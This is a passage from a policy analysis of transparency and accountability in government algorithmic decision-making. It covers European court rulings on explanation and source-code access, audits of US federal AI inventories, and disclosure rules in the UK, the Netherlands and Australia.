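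Printing the log-odds formula alone would therefore not be enough for claim 48213. The benefits agency should list the recorded inputs and their effect on the score. Ideally, it would also name the months it compared, because matching April with December is part of "how" it used the income data.

The word "actually" matters most for complex models. It appears to rule out a plausible account that does not match what the system did. But the press release sets no accuracy standard for post-hoc explanations, so it is unclear how closely an explanation must approximate a deep network. The ruling makes general descriptions harder to defend. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian administrative court had earlier accepted disclosure of the weights that factors carry across all cases. Those weights do not show how the system used a particular person's data.

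The Court also limited the use of trade secrets to refuse access. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. In the EU, a public body that bought a secret score like Houston's therefore could not refuse access simply by citing its supplier's trade secrets.

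Dun & Bradstreet is a private firm, but the GDPR provision that the Court interpreted also applies to public authorities. National courts must follow that interpretation in similar cases, including disputes with a benefits agency. The main obstacle for claimants is that the right is certain only for automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling helps them where one public body calculates a score and another relies strongly on it. If the same agency calculates the score and makes the decision, a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning. It would have good reason to do so, because otherwise an agency could avoid the duty by doing the scoring itself.

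### Access to source code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled on BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether applicants qualify for a discount meant for vulnerable households. Applicants receive a result without reasons. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for public transparency, asked for the source code in 2018. It obtained the technical specification and test results, but the authorities refused to release the code.

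The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) recounts why two lower courts had sided with the government. The courts cited intellectual property and a ministry official's warning that attackers could study the code for weaknesses. The official thought attackers might then access data on disability or gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The appeal court also accepted that the program was only a tool and that judges could still review the legality of each decision.

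The Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. According to Civio (2025), the court stressed that an error in such a program has a "multiplier effect", unlike an occasional mistake by one person, and can deny thousands of people a benefit. The government had described only general risks, without showing what specific harm disclosure would cause. Its intellectual property claim was also weak, since it owned the program and was not selling it. The court added that outside scrutiny can improve security by revealing weaknesses. The lower courts' point about reviewing each decision is also flawed because applicants who receive no reasons may never realise that they have grounds to sue.

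Civio reads the ruling as covering every public algorithm that affects citizens. The principle is broad, but courts must weigh the specific risks in each case, so an agency with evidence of a real security threat could still win. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing requests that would cite the judgment, and that its priorities included algorithms in social security and public employment services.

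The Spanish and EU rulings are compatible because they serve different audiences. Programmers can compare BOSCO's code with the regulation and find errors on everyone's behalf, while an applicant needs to know how the program treated their own data. Releasing the code is useful because BOSCO checks written legal conditions, whereas a deep network would remain opaque even if its code were released.

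### Justification or explanation?

Górski argues that the law should require a justification rather than a technical explanation. His August 2026 article uses credit scoring as its example. He starts from a distinction in the philosophy of science between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may be influenced by intuition or mood, but the parties expect the judgment to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a description of the judge's brain activity.

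Górski argues that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP describe only how a system arrives at a result, and do so imperfectly. He cites earlier studies in which lawyers found such explanations alien to the facts and arguments they normally work with. Even with full access to code, weights and training data, an ordinary person would not know how to respond to a decision. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they satisfy a rule without helping anyone. In his view, a bank should not defer to a credit score without further reasons, just as a judge should not simply write that an expert had settled the case.

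This fits public administration well, because a statement of reasons is already a justification of this kind. For claim 48213, the statement would be a letter giving the two dated income figures, which the claimant could refute with a payslip.

The main objection is that a justification written after a decision may hide its real cause. If an official follows a score and then looks for a respectable reason, the person affected will argue against that reason while the score still determines the outcome. Górski accepts that a decision and its justification can have different sources. He suggests that language models could write justifications, but acknowledges that these might only seem convincing and might contain false information. He proposes adding logical rules written by experts as a remedy, but these would not show whether the official would have decided differently without the score.

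The Houston case shows that a justification can be formally adequate and still achieve little. The district sent some teachers letters saying it had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them because their scores showed insufficient student growth. The letters gave a fact and an accepted ground for dismissal, but no teacher could check the fact. In the childcare benefits affair, the authority could justify a demand for repayment by citing a real error and the rule as then applied, without disclosing that the parent's nationality had prompted the investigation.

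Courts therefore need justification for some complaints and explanation for others. A court deciding whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit needs the facts and the rule, and Górski is right that a chart of feature attributions adds little. If the complaint is that an agency discriminated, or that its official merely approved a score, the court needs evidence of what caused the decision, and the decision log and tests on the model can supply some of it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports keeping both justification and explanation, because it requires an account that is intelligible and describes what the company actually did.

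### What litigated cases can prove

Court cases are a biased sample of government decisions because plaintiffs usually need money, expert help and patience. The Houston teachers had a union's support, Civio spent seven years on its case, and the Idaho court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work. People also have to know that a system exists before they can challenge it. In the Netherlands, organisations brought the SyRI case because people often did not know that the system had flagged them.

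Agencies often settle when they expect to lose, so some of the worst cases never produce a full judgment. The Houston opinion, for instance, established only that the teachers' claim was strong enough for a trial. Unsuccessful cases are also easy to overlook. The Houston opinion describes three earlier, failed challenges to similar teacher ratings in Florida and Tennessee. Those teachers argued mainly that the ratings were irrational, a claim that US courts reject if a policy has any reasonable connection to its aim. The claim that survived in Houston was the narrower one that nobody could check whether a score was correct.

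The cases can prove that a particular failure happened and show what a court required in response. They also produce evidence that is hard to get any other way. Some of the flaws in Idaho's data, for example, came to light when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned state officials under oath. The cases cannot show how often government systems fail, or whether systems that end up in court are worse than others.

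The sample provides the least evidence about the most complex models. Idaho added up dollar amounts, Robodebt averaged incomes, BOSCO checks eligibility conditions, and the Dutch government described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree. No court in these cases had to decide whether an agency may use a deep network that it has fully disclosed but that nobody can understand.

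## What public records show about practice

Court cases cover only systems that somebody had the means to challenge. Public inventories cover thousands more, but agencies write their own entries. Auditors and parliamentary committees check some of what the agencies report.

### What the US inventory counts

US federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. According to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop, part of the 70% increase comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Most of the 3,611 uses are still in development or on trial, and agencies have retired about 9%.

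The inventory includes many systems that do not yet affect anyone. It leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Defense officials told GAO that their department had 378 AI uses in February 2026.

What counts as AI also changes. In a March 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, GAO noted that agencies had to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024. A US agency using the invented benefits formula, which is a regression model, could have listed it in 2023 and dropped it in 2024, even though the formula still flagged the same claims.

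High-impact uses are concentrated in a few agencies. GovExec (2026) counted 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, almost half of all such uses. The Social Security Administration is a closer match for the benefits agency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 17 of the Administration's listed uses, about half, support service delivery and benefits processing.

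### The April 2026 deadline

Under M-25-21, the memorandum that governs their AI, civilian agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact systems or stop using those systems. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared the answers with the updated inventories.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
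|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from records |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance and filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
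| State | Two uses met some requirements, but neither entry had information on an appeal process; retired a third use |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
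| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory |

The Department of Labor's claim of full compliance covers one tool, while the Department of Veterans Affairs had to fill in nine fields for each of 90 systems, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Both departments reported on their own compliance, and a NASA spokesperson has given an assurance that the agency's own inventory did not fully support.

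*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private tally by AI Analytics, found that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten of the 41 reporting agencies provided no information. These omissions are not necessarily violations. The National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, had no safeguards to report because they identified no high-impact uses. An agency may also have a safeguard but leave the field blank. Even so, affected people will find it hard to use an appeal route that the agency has not published.

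### Taking systems out of the high-impact category

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would seriously obstruct the agency's work, but FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. More often, agencies decide that a use they had presumed to be high-impact is not. The 2025 inventory includes 110 such uses, and counting them all as high-impact would make that category about a quarter larger.

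Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified the decision by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, the test in M-25-21. She considers the test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all.

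Claim 48213 shows why Friedler's dividing line would be easier to apply. The benefits agency could argue that its score only opens a review and that the caseworker makes the decision. The claimant could answer that a caseworker who suspends a payment after 40 seconds is relying mainly on the score. But both would accept that the score was part of the process.

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, down from about 16% for the equivalent categories in the previous one. Relabelling is one possible reason for the drop, but the criteria also changed, and the 2025 share would be about 14% without NASA's many research entries. Some relabelling is reasonable. Energy's change may well be correct, because a general office assistant like Copilot is seldom used to decide anything about a person's rights.

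The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection, the border agency within DHS, had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had removed the tool's previously published safeguard information. DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, so readers can dispute its reasoning. It said officers use the database as an advanced search tool and not as the principal basis for a decision.

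Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices by calling a system a pilot, since small, short pilots are exempt. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to pilot status and removed its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The department itself reported that the tool had been in operation since September 2025.

The US Department of Homeland Security raised a passenger-screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that the tool could lead to somebody being refused travel or detained. If the tool can have those consequences, an appeal process is applicable.

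### What an entry tells the affected person

ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against government databases. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* describes the app's entry in the DHS AI inventory. In the entry, ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which the border agency operates. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answers that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gives no monitoring results or error rate.

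GAO found in February 2026 that the DHS AI inventory contained the required information, but agencies can fill in every required field without disclosing how often a system is wrong. Someone misidentified by a face-matching app in the inventory could learn from its entry that the app exists and which agency runs the matching, but not which stored photograph the app matched to their face or how close the match was.

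The benefits agency's entry might describe a system that scores claims for likely errors, with a caseworker reviewing every flag and a right of appeal for claimants. This would be accurate even if the matching program compared April data with December data, so a claimant would need the record of their own case to find the mistake. The entry is still useful, because a claimant who knows that a score exists can ask for the data behind it.

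Public AI inventories are less useful to the people affected when agencies update them late. According to FedScoop, ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but the public inventory listed it as not yet deployed until the July 2026 update. For about a year, people who suspected that a mistranslation had harmed their case could not have learned from the inventory that software might be responsible.

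### What auditors found behind the entries

Auditors can interview staff and compare the public list with internal documents, so their findings are stronger evidence than the agencies' own statements. But auditors tend to choose agencies where they expect problems or where legislators have asked for a review, so their findings can't be generalized to government as a whole.

Some gaps between internal and public lists are lawful. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and GAO found that 65 of them were sensitive or exempt research projects that the agency did not have to publish. About half of the agency's active AI uses were therefore missing from the public list, even without any reporting errors.

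Quality problems were also common, and GAO found at least one in 62 of the entries. More than a quarter did not state how the system was supposed to benefit the agency, and nearly a tenth did not give its stage of development or status. Some uses took years to appear. The IRS, for example, began work in November 2022 on a tool for spotting insider threats and listed it in June 2025.

The IRS had also left out tools supplied by contractors, including the AI that the company ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities and several tools that IRS criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. Officials did not know that ID.me was using AI. An agency that doesn't know it is using AI cannot log what the AI does or explain the result.

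GAO and the IRS disagreed about one entry. The IRS had built a model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units were now using it to choose returns for enforcement audits. The IRS listed these as one use because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each setting had different risks and affected different taxpayers. GAO has the better case, because being picked for enforcement is more serious than being picked for research, and a model that works well for one group of taxpayers may work badly for another.

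Lack of staff explains some of these failures. The team that maintained the IRS inventory lost more than three-quarters of its people in 2025, and the agency suspended its quality reviews of entries. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

A second auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, looked at how the IRS tested its AI data. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data for their AI uses, but only one of five cases had documents describing the tests. Managers admitted that they had not made documentation a priority. Without records, outsiders cannot confirm whether the checks were thorough. The IRS committed to completing impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, about seven months after the federal deadline.

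The Small Business Administration (SBA) was among the agencies that identified no high-impact uses in April, but its inspector general disagreed in September. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had left a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. Managers maintained that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that detecting fraud in government benefits is high-impact, so the inspector general's reading seems more natural. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

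The SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. When GAO asked why there had been none before, officials could not determine the reason, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

The largest known gaps in public AI inventories are in immigration enforcement. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to records advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit. EconoTimes reports that the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but kept off its public inventory without formal justification. Some of these uses might have qualified for an exemption, but nobody can tell which without a written justification.

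### The United Kingdom and the Netherlands

British government departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records there in January 2025. Glitch, a charity, notes in its response to the inquiry, *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, that the committee called for better compliance. Calculating a compliance rate would also require a count of the tools that should have been recorded.

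In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit compared central government's AI systems with the public algorithm register. It asked 70 organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, so most of the omissions broke no rule, and the register may have improved since. The comparison still shows that a voluntary register can leave out most of the AI systems a government is using or trying out.

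In 2022, a House of Lords committee called for a mandatory register of algorithms in the justice system. The committee warned that without one it was virtually impossible to find out where and how particular algorithms were in use, according to UKAuthority's *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system*.

Four years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reported a similar problem across the economy. It found that people often don't know AI is affecting their rights, that it is unclear why opaque systems produce the results they do, and that gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. One of its examples was the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

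The committee drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, whose witnesses included campaigners, technology firms and the minister for AI. This is good evidence that the problems exist, but the committee did not measure how many people they affect. The government had two months to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

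### Australia

*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, identified 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. In October 2025, OAIC staff searched each agency's website as an ordinary member of the public might, to see whether they could tell if the agency was automating decisions.

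| What the agency's published information showed | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Confirmed that it automates decisions | 4 |
| Mentioned automated decisions without confirming that it makes them | 9 |
| Did not mention the subject | 10 |

Of the 23 agencies examined by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), four confirmed that they automated decisions but were unclear about how, and none of the 23 had published a policy on it. The other 19 had authority to automate decisions but may not have used it, and the OAIC did not ask agencies what they actually did. It found outside evidence, such as media articles and independent reviews, that two of the 19 were probably automating decisions. Four of the six likely users had therefore disclosed it, though the true number of users could be higher.

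An agency's wording can also mislead. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* describes a regulator that said it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. But a register limited to AI would also leave out a scheme like Robodebt, which relied on simple averaging. The OAIC therefore recommends that agencies disclose every type of automation, from basic calculators to machine learning.

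From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many businesses to disclose certain automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The duty covers computer programs that use personal information to make decisions with significant effects on people, or that contribute substantially and directly to such decisions. According to OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone, and which kinds they help to make. Because the duty includes programs that help an official decide, an agency cannot avoid it just by having a caseworker sign each decision.

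The duty covers only the privacy policy. Organisations do not have to notify the people affected, who gain no right to ask for more information or contest a decision. The OAIC calls the duty less onerous than a Western Australian state law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the federal rule, the benefits agency could comply by adding "income and address history" and "decisions to review or suspend payments" to an online privacy policy that few claimants will read. Under the Western Australian law, it would have to notify the claimant that it uses automation, explain how on request, and let the claimant ask for a person to step in.
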